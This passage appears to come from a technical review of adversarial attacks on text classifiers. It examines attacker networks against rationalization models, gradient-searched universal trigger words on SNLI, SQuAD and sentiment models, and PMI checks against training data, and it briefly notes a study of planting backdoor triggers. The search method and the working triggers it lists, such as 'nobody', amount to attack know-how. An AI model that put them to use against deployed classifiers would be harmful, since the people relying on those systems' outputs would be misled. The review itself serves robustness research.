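Among the selected fragments, the PMI of the full stop and "positive" is $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or about 0.85. A predictor that labels full stops "positive" and commas "negative" is right 90% of the time. Training then strengthens the pattern, because once the predictor labels fragments this way, the generator can lower the penalty by selecting full stops from the remaining 100 positive reviews and commas from the remaining 100 negative ones, until the accuracy is perfect.

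A system like this might classify new reviews well too. To select a full stop from a positive review, the generator must first recognise that the review is positive, presumably from the praise in it. The full stop then only encodes the generator's classification for the predictor. The predictor relies on the full stop, but the system as a whole relies on the praise, so the full stop is worthless to the user as an explanation. Accuracy alone cannot reveal this. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already described such a code, with a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, and called it "degeneration".

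The generator's selection can also keep patterns from reaching the predictor. *Backdooring Rationalization* (2026) reports that conventional methods of planting a trigger fail against rationalization models, and attributes this to the generator. A planted date can only influence the predictor if the generator selects it. A rationalization model could therefore be unaffected by a planted date and still rely on full stops that nobody planted.

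### Random fragments of 10%

Liu and colleagues first present evidence from Beer-Aroma, the dataset whose labels concern a beer's smell. They removed accuracy from the generator's objective and left only the penalties on length and continuity, so the generator selected about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. To test whether the fragments simply contained enough real sentiment, they gave them to the full-text predictor, which scored only about 58%. They conclude that the predictor trained on fragments learned to use trivial patterns.

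The 95% appears to be accuracy on the training reviews, because a separate chart gives the validation results, which were poor for the predictor trained on fragments. The poor results weaken the link to the full-stop example, since a code based on full stops could carry over to new reviews. Training also did not reward the generator in this experiment for matching fragments to labels, so it did not encourage a code. Memorisation is a simpler explanation, and memorised fragments are no help with new reviews. Training reviews for aroma average 144 words, so a fragment is about 14 words long, which is enough to tell most of the 30,338 training reviews apart. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor validation results to overfitting on trivial patterns. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit labels to nearly meaningless fragments, but not that joint training with a generator makes it do so.

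The 58% is also a rough measure of how much sentiment the fragments contain, because the full-text predictor had trained on whole reviews and may have missed evidence that a predictor trained on short fragments would catch. Human annotators marked 15.6% of the words in the aroma test reviews as the evidence for the label. If the generator picked 14 words independently at random, about 91% of its fragments would include at least one marked word, although that word could be one like "the" that carries no sentiment. The poor validation results are better evidence that the fragments contained little usable sentiment, because they come from a predictor trained on fragments of the same kind.

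### The attacker's objective and its success rates

The attacker is a third network, with the same type of architecture as the generator. It also reads the whole review and selects a fragment, but its training rewards the wrong label. With $f_a$ for the attacker, $\theta_a$ for its weights, $f_p$ for the predictor and $H_c$ for the cross-entropy, the objective for two classes is

$$\min_{\theta_a} H_c\big(1-Y,\;f_p(f_a(X))\big)$$

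The predictor's weights stay fixed while the attacker learns. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the predictor gives the opposite of the true label, $f_p(f_a(X))=1-Y$. Against the predictor in the punctuation example, the attacker can select a full stop from each of the 1,000 negative reviews and a comma from each of the 1,000 positive ones, for an attack success rate of 100%.

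In this attack, the attacker takes the generator's place and passes a fragment of the unedited review directly to the predictor. Someone who could only submit a doctored review couldn't do this, because the generator would still choose what the predictor receives. The attack success rate therefore describes how the predictor responds to fragments, which is what Liu and colleagues want to inspect, but it may greatly overstate how easily an outsider could fool the whole system.

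They measured the attack success rate for ordinary training, with an attacker learning alongside, and for a modified version that adds a term to the predictor's training. They published the results only as curves, with one chart for each of the three beer datasets at each selection level, so readers have to estimate the values from the charts. At 20% selection, they call the ordinary rate "remarkably high" and put the rate with the added term at around 50%. They don't comment on the values at 10% and 30%.

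When the generator chose the fragments, the ordinary predictors misclassified between 12.9% and 20.3% of reviews, depending on the dataset and selection level. An attack success rate far above this shows that a different fragment of the same review can change the prediction. But this error rate is too low a baseline for judging what the predictor has learned, because the attacker can also withhold all the useful evidence, and random labels would then be wrong 50% of the time if the classes are balanced. Even without an attacker, the full-text predictor was wrong on about 42% of the random fragments. Only the part of the attack success rate above roughly 42% to 50% needs further explanation.

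### Real praise in negative reviews

That excess is evidence of trivial patterns only if the attacker has nothing more meaningful to select. In Liu and colleagues' toy example, negative reviews contain no real praise for the attacker to find, but actual reviews are often mixed. Someone who dislikes a beer's smell may still write that it has a lovely colour. A predictor that responds only to sentiment will classify "lovely colour" as positive, so the attack succeeds even though the predictor has not learned a trivial pattern such as punctuation.

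Chang and colleagues built a similar adversary to find evidence of this kind. Their method aims to show the pros and cons in a text, using two generators and a discriminator for each class. For the class "positive", one generator selects fragments from positive reviews and the other selects fragments from negative reviews. Both learn to select fragments that the discriminator will classify as coming from positive reviews, while the discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart. Chang and colleagues report that the fragments selected as evidence against the true label agreed well with human judgement. An adversary trained to make a negative review look positive can therefore select genuine praise.

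Their theory also explains why an attack can be informative in spite of this. In an idealised model where words occur independently of one another, let $p_i$ be the share of positive reviews from which the first generator selects word $i$, and $q_i$ the share of negative reviews that contain the word. The best strategy for the second generator is to select it from a share

$$\min(p_i,q_i)$$

of the negative reviews. If the first generator selects "delicious" from 40% of positive reviews but only 10% of negative reviews contain the word, the second can match it in just 10%. It can match a full stop every time, because every review has one. The adversary can therefore copy a trivial pattern without limit, but it can copy praise only where a negative review contains some.

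This suggests a rough benchmark for the beer reviews. Let $m$ be the share of reviews that contain real sentiment opposed to their label. Suppose that a predictor responds only to sentiment, that the attacker finds all the opposing sentiment, and that the predictor's answers are wrong half the time on the neutral fragments from the other reviews. Then

$$\text{attack success rate}=m+\frac{1-m}{2}=\frac{1+m}{2}$$

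If 20% of the reviews are mixed, the rate is 60%, and if 60% are mixed, it is 80%. A rate of 80% would therefore be strong evidence of trivial patterns in a dataset with few mixed reviews, but almost no evidence in one with many. Liu and colleagues report neither the share of mixed reviews nor what the successful fragments contained. Sorting a sample of a few hundred fragments by hand into praise, criticism and neutral text would largely settle the question.

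Their formal argument leaves the same gap. It shows that if a fragment occurs in both classes, some way of selecting text will make it indicate either class as strongly as one likes. It also shows that this is impossible for a fragment that occurs in only one class. The full stop clearly falls under the first result, but so does praise that occurs in even a few negative reviews. The second result covers only praise that never occurs in them. The argument establishes that an attacker can expose a trivial pattern if the predictor uses one, but not that every successful attack has exposed one.

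An attacker can also fool a predictor that has learned from real sentiment in a way the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 52% for the lone word "the" and 48% for "of". Training may never have corrected these small leanings, because the generator seldom selects either word by itself. The attacker can select "the" from negative reviews and "of" from positive ones and succeed every time. The predictor does rely on these words by the usual definition, but their effect is tiny and absent from its ordinary predictions. Average probabilities for the attacked fragments would distinguish this case from one in which the predictor gives a full stop a 95% chance of being positive.

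The attacker has more freedom than the generator to find such fragments. Liu and colleagues kept the length penalty for the attacker but dropped the continuity penalty, reasoning that trivial patterns are often scattered through a text. This broadens the search, but it also allows kinds of fragments that the predictor rarely received during training.

### The added training term and the 0.75 bound

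Liu and colleagues call their full method Attack to Inspection and Instruction (A2I). The inspection is the attack. The instruction is an extra term that trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's fragment $Z_A$:

$$\min_{\theta_p} H_c\big([0.5,\,0.5],\;f_p(Z_A)\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator and predictor learn from the true labels, and the predictor also learns to output 50/50 on the attacker's fragments. In the second, both networks stay fixed while the attacker learns to select fragments that fool the updated predictor. With $n$ classes, the attacker targets a randomly chosen wrong class, and the predictor's target on the attacker's fragments becomes $1/n$ for each class.

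The attacker could select real praise from mixed reviews, and the extra term would then train the predictor to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues raise this risk and begin their answer by assuming that real praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews that contain praise, $P_2$ the share of negative reviews that do, and $f$ the probability of "positive" that the predictor gives to praise. The generator selects the praise from positive reviews, where the target is 1. The attacker selects it from negative reviews, where the target is 0.5. With $n$ reviews in each class, the loss is

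$$L=-nP_1\log f-\frac{nP_2}{2}\big[\log f+\log(1-f)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{P_1+P_2/2}{f}=\frac{P_2/2}{1-f}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad f=\frac{P_1+P_2/2}{P_1+P_2}$$

This is the average of the targets 1 and 0.5, weighted by how often each occurs. $f$ is 0.75 when praise is equally common in both classes, and higher when praise is more common in positive reviews. For instance, if all positive reviews and 20% of negative ones contain praise, $f$ is about 0.92. Under these assumptions, the extra term makes the predictor less confident about praise, but the predictor still outputs "positive".

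The bound depends on the generator never selecting praise from a negative review. If it does so in a share $c$ of negative reviews, the predictor is also trained on praise with a target of 0, and the result becomes $(P_1+P_2/2)/(P_1+P_2+c)$. With $P_1=P_2=1$ and $c=0.5$, that is 0.6 instead of 0.75. The predictor will still label praise as positive as long as $c$ is smaller than $P_1$, so the conclusion holds even if the generator is moderately unreliable.

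The same calculation makes the attack success rate harder to interpret. A predictor that gives praise a 0.75 probability of being positive labels it positive, so the attacker still succeeds whenever it finds praise in a negative review. The benchmark of $(1+m)/2$ therefore still applies after the term is added. If many reviews are mixed, the rate should stay well above 50%, but Liu and colleagues report around 50%. Either the attacker rarely found opposing sentiment, or the predictor had learned to tell praise in negative reviews from praise in positive ones.

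They favour the second explanation and describe two ways it could happen. A positive review may contain strong praise and mild criticism, and if the two differ in style, the predictor can learn to treat mild remarks as neutral. A review may also give opinions on different aspects of the beer. In a dataset labelled for appearance, the attacker may select a remark about taste, which the predictor should learn to ignore. The review in their full-stop example is labelled positive for appearance and also mentions "nice carbonation" and a "nice flavor profile".

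They cite the rate of around 50% as some support for this account, which is plausible. Under this account, though, the attack may have found a wider range of faults. A predictor that judges appearance from praise of the taste relies on the wrong evidence, but this is a very different fault from relying on full stops. If the added term corrects both, a fall in the attack success rate doesn't show which fault the ordinary predictor had.

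### A rate of 50% as the training target

Liu and colleagues do not discuss a more basic limitation of the fall to around 50%. The added term trains the predictor to be undecided on the attacker's fragments, and the rate measures how undecided it is on those fragments. A rate near 50% therefore partly confirms that the training met its target. It is weaker evidence that the predictor has stopped using trivial patterns in general, because the predictor may have learned to be undecided only about the patterns this attacker tried. A stronger test would freeze the finished predictor, train a new attacker against it from scratch and score that attacker on unseen reviews.

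Comparing the generator's selections with the passages that human annotators marked gives better evidence, because no training term directly rewards this agreement. Agreement is usually measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected words that the annotators marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the generator selected). The table shows F1 and the ordinary error rate, in per cent, without and with the A2I term.

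| Dataset | Share selected | F1, ordinary | F1, A2I | Error, ordinary | Error, A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 20.3 | 17.2 |
| Appearance | 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Appearance | 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Aroma | 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Aroma | 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| Aroma | 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| Palate | 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
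| Palate | 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 17.4 | 13.4 |
| Palate | 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 |

F1 rose in all nine settings, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points, and the error rate fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The term also raised F1 in all nine settings when added to FR, a stronger method in which the generator and predictor share part of their network. These gains fit the claim that the ordinary predictor was giving the generator poor guidance. The error rates also count against the worry that the term makes the predictor ignore real sentiment, since that should have raised them.

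The same results make widespread use of full stops unlikely, at least in some settings. At the 20% selection level for appearance, annotators had marked 69.8% of the words that the ordinary generator selected, compared with about 18.5% expected from random selection. The generator was mostly passing on relevant text, yet Liu and colleagues describe the attack success rate as remarkably high on all three datasets at this level. A high rate evidently doesn't require a generator that has collapsed into selecting punctuation.

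### Which reviews the rate covers

Liu and colleagues do not state whether they scored the attack on the training, development or annotated test reviews. The choice matters because the class balance differs greatly between the three. Each cell shows the number of positive reviews, then the number of negative reviews.

| Dataset | Training | Development | Annotated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 16,891 / 16,891 | 6,628 / 2,103 | 923 / 13 |
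| Aroma | 15,169 / 15,169 | 6,579 / 2,218 | 848 / 29 |
| Palate | 13,652 / 13,652 | 6,740 / 2,000 | 785 / 20 |

If a predictor answered "positive" to every fragment the attacker selected, the attack success rate for appearance would be 50% on the training reviews, 24% on the development reviews and 1.4% on the annotated ones. If it always answered "negative", the rates would be 50%, 76% and 98.6%. The rate on the annotated reviews would therefore depend almost entirely on the positive class.

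Scoring on the training reviews would cause a second problem, because both the predictor and the attacker have learned from them. The experiment with random fragments showed how far training accuracy can differ from performance on new reviews. The predictor may have memorised fragments of individual reviews, and the attacker may have learned which ones to use. The high attack success rate could then fall on new reviews.

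The F1 scores have a related weakness because they are computed on the annotated reviews, and for appearance only 13 of those 936 are negative. A generator that selected real praise from positive reviews and commas from negative ones would score very well, even if the predictor had learned to treat a comma as the sign of a negative review.

The error rates probably come from the annotated reviews too. The hotel experiments use three other datasets with 200 annotated reviews each, and every accuracy in their results table is a multiple of 0.5%, as it must be if measured on 200 reviews. If the beer accuracies were measured the same way, they also cover almost only positive reviews. A predictor that always answered "positive" would then have an error rate of only 1.4% for appearance, far below any in the table. In that case, we could learn little from either the ordinary error or the F1 about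 how the predictors handled negative reviews.

Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all the text experiments. The seed fixes the starting weights and other random choices, and a different one could lead the generator and predictor to settle on different fragments. They argue that a consistent gain across 12 combinations of dataset and selection level is unlikely to be luck. The consistency helps, but the nine beer results are not independent, because they use the same benchmark and seed. Each attack success rate curve comes from a single training run.

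Their experiments on classifying graphs (networks of connected nodes) give some idea of how much results can depend on the seed. They averaged these results over five seeds because training was less stable. On one dataset, the A2I term raised F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5, so the gain was about 1.8 times its standard error. On the other, F1 rose from 43.2 to 44.6, a gain of about 0.7 times its standard error. Both gains could be due to chance. Training on text may be steadier, but we would need repeated runs to measure by how much.

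### Predictors that could serve as controls

The most direct control would be a predictor trained only on passages that people had marked as evidence. It could not have learned a code from a generator, so the attack success rate against it would measure how much mixed reviews and small leanings can raise the rate. Liu and colleagues report no attack on such a predictor. The beer annotations are hardly enough to train one, since they include only 13 to 29 negative reviews per dataset. The hotel annotations are nearly balanced between the classes, but 200 reviews is a small training set.

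Two other controls need no human annotation. One is the full-text predictor from the experiment with random fragments, which trained without a generator. The other is a predictor trained on random fragments that the researchers draw afresh each time a review comes up, so that no lasting link can form between a fragment and a label. This second predictor would also be used to short texts, which makes the comparison fairer. (A removal test on the finished system would address the separate matter of whether its ordinary predictions depend on a particular pattern.)

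Suppose a new attacker succeeded on 85% of unseen reviews against the ordinary predictor and on 80% against the one trained on fresh random fragments. Most of the 85% would come from something other than selection by a generator, such as real praise in negative reviews. If the attacker succeeded on only 55% against the predictor trained on random fragments, the 30-point gap would be good evidence that the generator's selection had created a correlation.

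## Trigger words found by search and checked against the training data

In the beer-review experiment, the attacker network could select a different fragment from every review, so its success rate didn't show which patterns had fooled the predictor. These patterns are easier to identify when researchers search for a single word that works on every input, because they can look that word up in the training data. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched trained models for universal adversarial triggers, which are words or short strings that push a model towards a chosen label whatever text they accompany. They then checked whether these words occurred mostly with that label in the training data.

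### The objective and the loop

Let $w$ be the trigger, $t$ the target label, and $p_t(w;x_i)$ the probability that the model gives to $t$ when $w$ stands in front of the clean input $x_i$. The search looks for the trigger with the lowest average penalty over inputs that belong to another class:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_t(w;x_i)$$

Testing every possible trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word combinations. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding $e$, and the gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the average penalty would change if those numbers shifted slightly. The predicted effect of replacing the current word $w$ with a candidate $v$ is

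$$(e_v-e_w)\cdot\nabla L$$

Suppose "the" has the embedding $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and the gradient is $(-1,\,2)$. A candidate with the embedding $(0.9,\,-0.3)$ has a predicted effect of $-1.5$, so it should lower the penalty. One with the embedding $(0.3,\,0.4)$ has a predicted effect of $+0.5$, so the search discards it.

The loop starts with "the" in front of every input in a batch. It computes the gradient, ranks the whole vocabulary by predicted effect, tests the top candidates on the batch (40 in the sentence-pair experiments below) and keeps the one with the lowest actual penalty. It then repeats these steps from the new word until the trigger stops improving. The candidates need testing because the predictions are accurate only for small changes in the embedding, and two words can have very different embeddings. For longer triggers, the loop updates the positions from left to right.

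### Single words on SNLI

The clearest results come from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. Each example pairs one sentence, the premise, with another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, and their habits made some words far more common under one label than the others.

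Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of each hypothesis. They searched for this word using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the DA model assigned to each label.

| True label | Added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46 | 8.58 | 1.96 |
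| Entailment | nobody | 0.15 | 0.42 | 99.43 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.06 | 98.40 | 1.54 |
| Neutral | none | 11.68 | 79.71 | 8.61 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.01 | 8.45 | 91.54 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 0.13 | 15.84 | 84.03 |
| Contradiction | none | 5.10 | 10.10 | 84.80 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 0.03 | 29.04 | 70.93 |

With "nobody" in front, the model labelled 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions, compared with 1.96% without it. Only 0.15% of the entailment pairs kept their correct label, so the attack made at least 99.8% of the correct predictions wrong. The success rate is therefore close to 100% whether it is measured over all entailment pairs or only those the model originally classified correctly.

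Some of these words arguably change the correct label. "Joyously" adds a claim that the premise may not support, which would make an entailed hypothesis neutral. "Nobody" is a negation, but it doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence that follows it, so the meaning of "nobody a woman makes a purchase" is unclear.

In the second step, Wallace and colleagues ranked all hypothesis words by their PMI with each label. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. They list ten trigger words for each target label, and all ten contradiction words were above the 97th percentile. Eight of the ten neutral words were above the 98th, but "underpaid" was at the 75th and "adoptive" at the 27th. The entailment words fit this pattern worst, with only five above the 95th percentile and "conspicuous" at the 22nd. Triggers rarely made a model answer "entailment", so these were only the best words the search could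 find for that label.

Ranking words by PMI can place rare words too high. If a word occurs only five times, always in contradictions, its PMI has the highest possible value for three equal classes, $\log_2 3$ or about 1.58. A word that occurs 1,000 times, with 970 of them in contradictions, scores slightly less, at 1.54. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to each word's count in each class before computing PMI, as earlier work on SNLI had done. This lowers the common word's score only to 1.30, but lowers the rare word's to 0.05.

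### Starting from the training data

The same researchers then ran the test in reverse, choosing words with very high PMI for contradiction, without searching the model, and putting them in front of entailment hypotheses. The DA model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". These correspond to untargeted attack success rates of 96% to 99%.

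Agreement in both directions is much better evidence than the success rate alone, because each direction covers a weakness in the other. Suppose 500 words have a high PMI for contradiction, but only ten of them affect the model, and for some other reason, such as the way it handles negation. A search would find those ten, and every trigger would have a high PMI even though the correlation played no part. The reverse test would reveal this, since most words picked by PMI would fail. Now suppose almost any extra word breaks the model. The reverse test would succeed for high-PMI words, but a search would not be especially likely to return words linked to the target label. The reverse test also selects words without using the model, so it can't simply have found a quirk in one set of weights.

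Of the three words, "tv" is the most convincing evidence of a spurious pattern because it adds no information about the scene, whereas "no" is a negation and "naked" may describe someone in the hypothesis. Three words on one model are a small sample, and the 2019 paper reports no comparable results for words with a low PMI.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found another sign that the models had stored these correlations. Instead of using real sentence pairs, they generated artificial text that ESIM assigned to a given class with high confidence, then searched for triggers that worked on it. They found "nobody" again, which reduced accuracy on real entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. When they left out the premise altogether, they found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which reduced accuracy to below 1%. The artificial text often made no sense, so these words must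 come from associations in the trained model and not from a careful comparison of two sentences.

Newer models can still exploit SNLI in this way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-small, a compact transformer, reached 61.6% accuracy after training on the hypotheses alone. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the same model reached 89.4% with both sentences. The paper argues that accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. The experiment shows that the correlations are available, but a model that receives both sentences may not use them for the same examples.

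### The 2024 repetition with random words

Five years later, Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found triggers on ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA-small. As a control, they also tested words drawn at random from the SNLI vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of validation pairs that ELECTRA-small misclassified.

| True label | No added word | Random words | Searched words | Searched minus random |
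|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 9.8 | 28.8 | 74.2 | 45.4 |
| Neutral | 13.3 | 16.0 | 74.2 | 58.2 |
| Contradiction | 8.9 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 7.9 |

For entailment pairs, the error rate rose by 64 points, and adding a random word accounts for about 19 of them. Most of those extra errors were "neutral" answers, which could be reasonable when the new word mentions something absent from the premise. For neutral pairs, the error rate rose by 61 points, and adding a random word accounts for less than 3 of them.

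The control is imperfect because some of the random words also correlated with a label. "Remain" appeared with the neutral label 62% of the time, compared with about a third for an unrelated word. The words found by search had much stronger correlations. "Nobody" and "cats" each appeared with the contradiction label 96% of the time, and "joyously" appeared only with neutral.

A control loses its value if researchers choose its words by their effect. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a student project that built on the 2019 code, includes a "random" attack on SNLI that sampled words at random but kept those that most damaged the model's predictions. One of them, "sisters", lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.6%, far below the 71.2% that Verma and Agarwal measured with unselected words. The "random" attack is a second search, so its success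 doesn't show that an arbitrary word would work.

Verma and Agarwal also continued training ELECTRA-small on 6,000 pairs, half of which contained trigger words spread evenly over the labels. Accuracy on attacked entailment pairs rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, and on attacked neutral pairs from 25.8% to 87.5%. Accuracy on clean pairs changed by less than two points in every class. This supports the view that the triggers had worked because they correlated with a label, since the new pairs broke that correlation. However, the model could also have learned to ignore an out-of-place word at the start of a hypothesis. A new trigger search on the retrained model would help distinguish these explanations.

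### Why contradiction pairs resist

No trigger word had much effect on contradiction pairs. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on these pairs fell by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model, compared with about 89 points for entailment pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair, so it can't exploit this tendency.

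Their suggestion explains the failure to produce "entailment" answers from either neutral or contradiction pairs, but not why "joyously" moved so few contradiction pairs to "neutral" when "championship" moved nearly all the entailment pairs there. Verma and Agarwal offer an explanation for both results. Contradiction hypotheses often already contain words that signal contradiction, such as "sleeping", and an added word has to outweigh them. Verma and Agarwal count 312 occurrences of the five words most closely tied to contradiction, against 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

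Those counts are too small to explain the result alone. Even the SNLI validation set contains about 3,300 contradiction pairs, so 312 occurrences would cover fewer than one pair in ten. The explanation therefore holds only if there are many other giveaway words, or combinations of weaker ones. Comparing the success rate on contradiction pairs with and without such words would test this explanation.

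Whatever the cause, the low rate doesn't mean that the added words have no effect on the models. In the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues, adding "joyously" reduced the same model's accuracy from 91% to below 0.1% on entailment pairs, but only from 79.5% to 59.5% on contradiction pairs. One would expect this difference if contradiction pairs have larger margins, so that the same shift in the model's scores changes fewer labels.

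### Rare words and uneven classes

The reverse test worked much less well on legal text. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms-of-service contracts. The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, further trained on labelled clauses. An eight-token trigger found by search reduced its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Eight words picked from the training data by their PMI with "fair" reduced it only to about 76%.

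PMI is a poor guide here because about 90% of the clauses are fair. A word that never occurs in an unfair clause has a PMI with "fair" of just $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15, and a word that occurs once in a fair clause reaches this maximum. Xu and colleagues therefore also used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by how often the word and label occur together:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=P(w,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(w,y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}$$

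If a word occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 clauses and 980 of those 1,000 are fair, its PMI is 0.12. That is slightly below the PMI of a word that occurs only once, in a fair clause, but its LMI is about 800 times as large. Eight words picked by LMI reduced the classifier's accuracy to around 60%.

That is roughly a third of the drop the searched trigger caused. Even this may overestimate the contribution of word correlations, because inserting eight unrelated words might also have lowered accuracy. The rest of the drop could come from combinations of words or from word fragments, which appear in several of the searched triggers. A ranking of single words would miss combinations even if they were real patterns in the data.

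*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) provides a more direct counterexample from essay scoring, where the most harmful triggers had the lowest PMI with the scores they affected most. The SNLI results would suggest the opposite. The paper lists PMI values for some of its triggers, all between 0.75 and 3.28, so these words did occur with the affected scores more often than chance would predict. Many triggers were archaic or rare words, such as "yawing", for which a PMI estimate rests on very few essays.

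### Triggers for question answering

In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where". They searched for words to place around it and put the resulting string at the start of the paragraph. They counted the attack as successful only if the model returned exactly the false answer.

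Wallace and colleagues adapted the PMI check by taking the four words before and after each true answer and measuring how strongly each word was linked with the question type. "Because", which the search had found, ranked first among words before answers to "why" questions. But other trigger words ranked near the bottom or never appeared next to an answer of the relevant type. For the reverse test, they built 20 triggers for each question type from random selections of the ten highest-ranking words and kept the one with the best average over five models. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on BiDAF, the model they had searched.

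| Question type | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

The high-PMI words noticeably helped the attack only for "who" questions, even though choosing the best of 20 triggers favours these words. Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations can't fully explain the SQuAD triggers.

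Two further experiments point to a different cause. Shuffling the words that surround the false answer lowered the average success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 1.7%, though it had a smaller effect on the other question types. PMI treats each word separately, so it can't detect a pattern that depends on word order. When every question was cut down to its question word, such as "who?" or "where?", the attack succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" questions, and 96% of the time for "why" questions. The model apparently selected text of the right type, such as a name for "who", and the trigger supplied it in a context that made it a likely answer.

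The model may well have learned to match types this way from the training data, since the answer to a "who" question is usually a name. The failed PMI check therefore rules out only one kind of data pattern. Matching types is partly sound, because a correct answer should have the right type, but a model that relies on it too heavily gives too little weight to the rest of the question.

### Words that are real evidence

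Wallace and colleagues used a lexicon to keep opinion words such as "amazing" out of their sentiment triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed such words in their search. Their trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" made the classifier label positive film reviews as negative, lowering accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Another trigger, "vividly thought-provoking captivating", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 89.3% to 9.3%.

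These attack success rates are above 90%, but they are almost no evidence that the classifier relies on spurious patterns, because a sentiment classifier should react to "lifeless". Letting three words outweigh a whole review may still be a flaw, but it is a flaw in how much weight the model gives to real evidence of sentiment.

Filtering with a word list can still leave sentiment words in the triggers. Singla and colleagues removed sentiment words using the same published lexicon, yet their triggers included "useless endurance useless", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. A reader would surely take "useless" as criticism. Researchers therefore also have to read the triggers and exclude any that express an opinion.

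The 2019 trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%, is a more plausible case of a spurious pattern. Calling a film a comedy doesn't praise it, but Arockiaraj and colleagues found "comedy" among the three most frequent words in positive training reviews after removing very common words, so the word may really correlate with positive labels. Wallace and colleagues published no PMI ranking for their sentiment triggers, so nobody can check them against the training data as closely as the SNLI words.

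Some triggers are not words that can be looked up in the training data. Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment model that reads individual characters by searching for four-character strings. One meaningless string containing punctuation lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. This string is very unlikely to have occurred in the training reviews, let alone to have predicted their labels.

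### Transfer to models outside the search

A trigger that works because of a correlation in the training data should also work on other models trained on that data, while one that exploits a peculiarity of one model's weights should usually fail on them. On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues tested this with a version of DA that had different word embeddings and was not used in the search. Five trigger words lowered its accuracy on entailment pairs by 90.3 points on average, slightly more than the 88.7 and 89.0 points for the two models used in the search. In the 2024 repetition, triggers transferred from ESIM to ELECTRA-small, which differ more in design.

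Individual words can differ widely in how well they transfer, however. Singla and colleagues tested triggers from ESIM on the DA model. "Nobody" worked equally well on both, but "whatsoever" left entailment accuracy at 0.6% on ESIM and 43% on DA. "Orangutan" lowered accuracy on neutral pairs from 88% to 12% on ESIM, but only from about 80% to 75% on DA. The success of "orangutan" on ESIM is therefore weak evidence about what other models learned from SNLI, and a study that reports only average transfer would hide these differences between words.

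Transfer rates should also be compared with a baseline. The trigger for "who" questions in SQuAD succeeded 48.3% of the time on BiDAF and 21.9%, 4.2% and 15.4% on three other models. The false answer alone succeeded 13.8% of the time on BiDAF and 14.5%, 1.0% and 10.4% on the others, so the words found by search added 34.5 points on BiDAF but only 3 to 7 points on the other models. This fits the weak result of the PMI check, though the trigger for "why" questions was more effective on one of the other models than on BiDAF.

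Successful transfer doesn't prove that the dataset caused the weakness. The SNLI models all trained on SNLI, but they also learned something about English, and that alone may lead them to associate "nobody" with contradiction. Testing the triggers on models trained on sentence pairs from another source, where the words correlate differently with the labels, would separate the two influences. The PMI check and its reverse are more specific because they concern the link between one word and one label.

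### Current language-model classifiers

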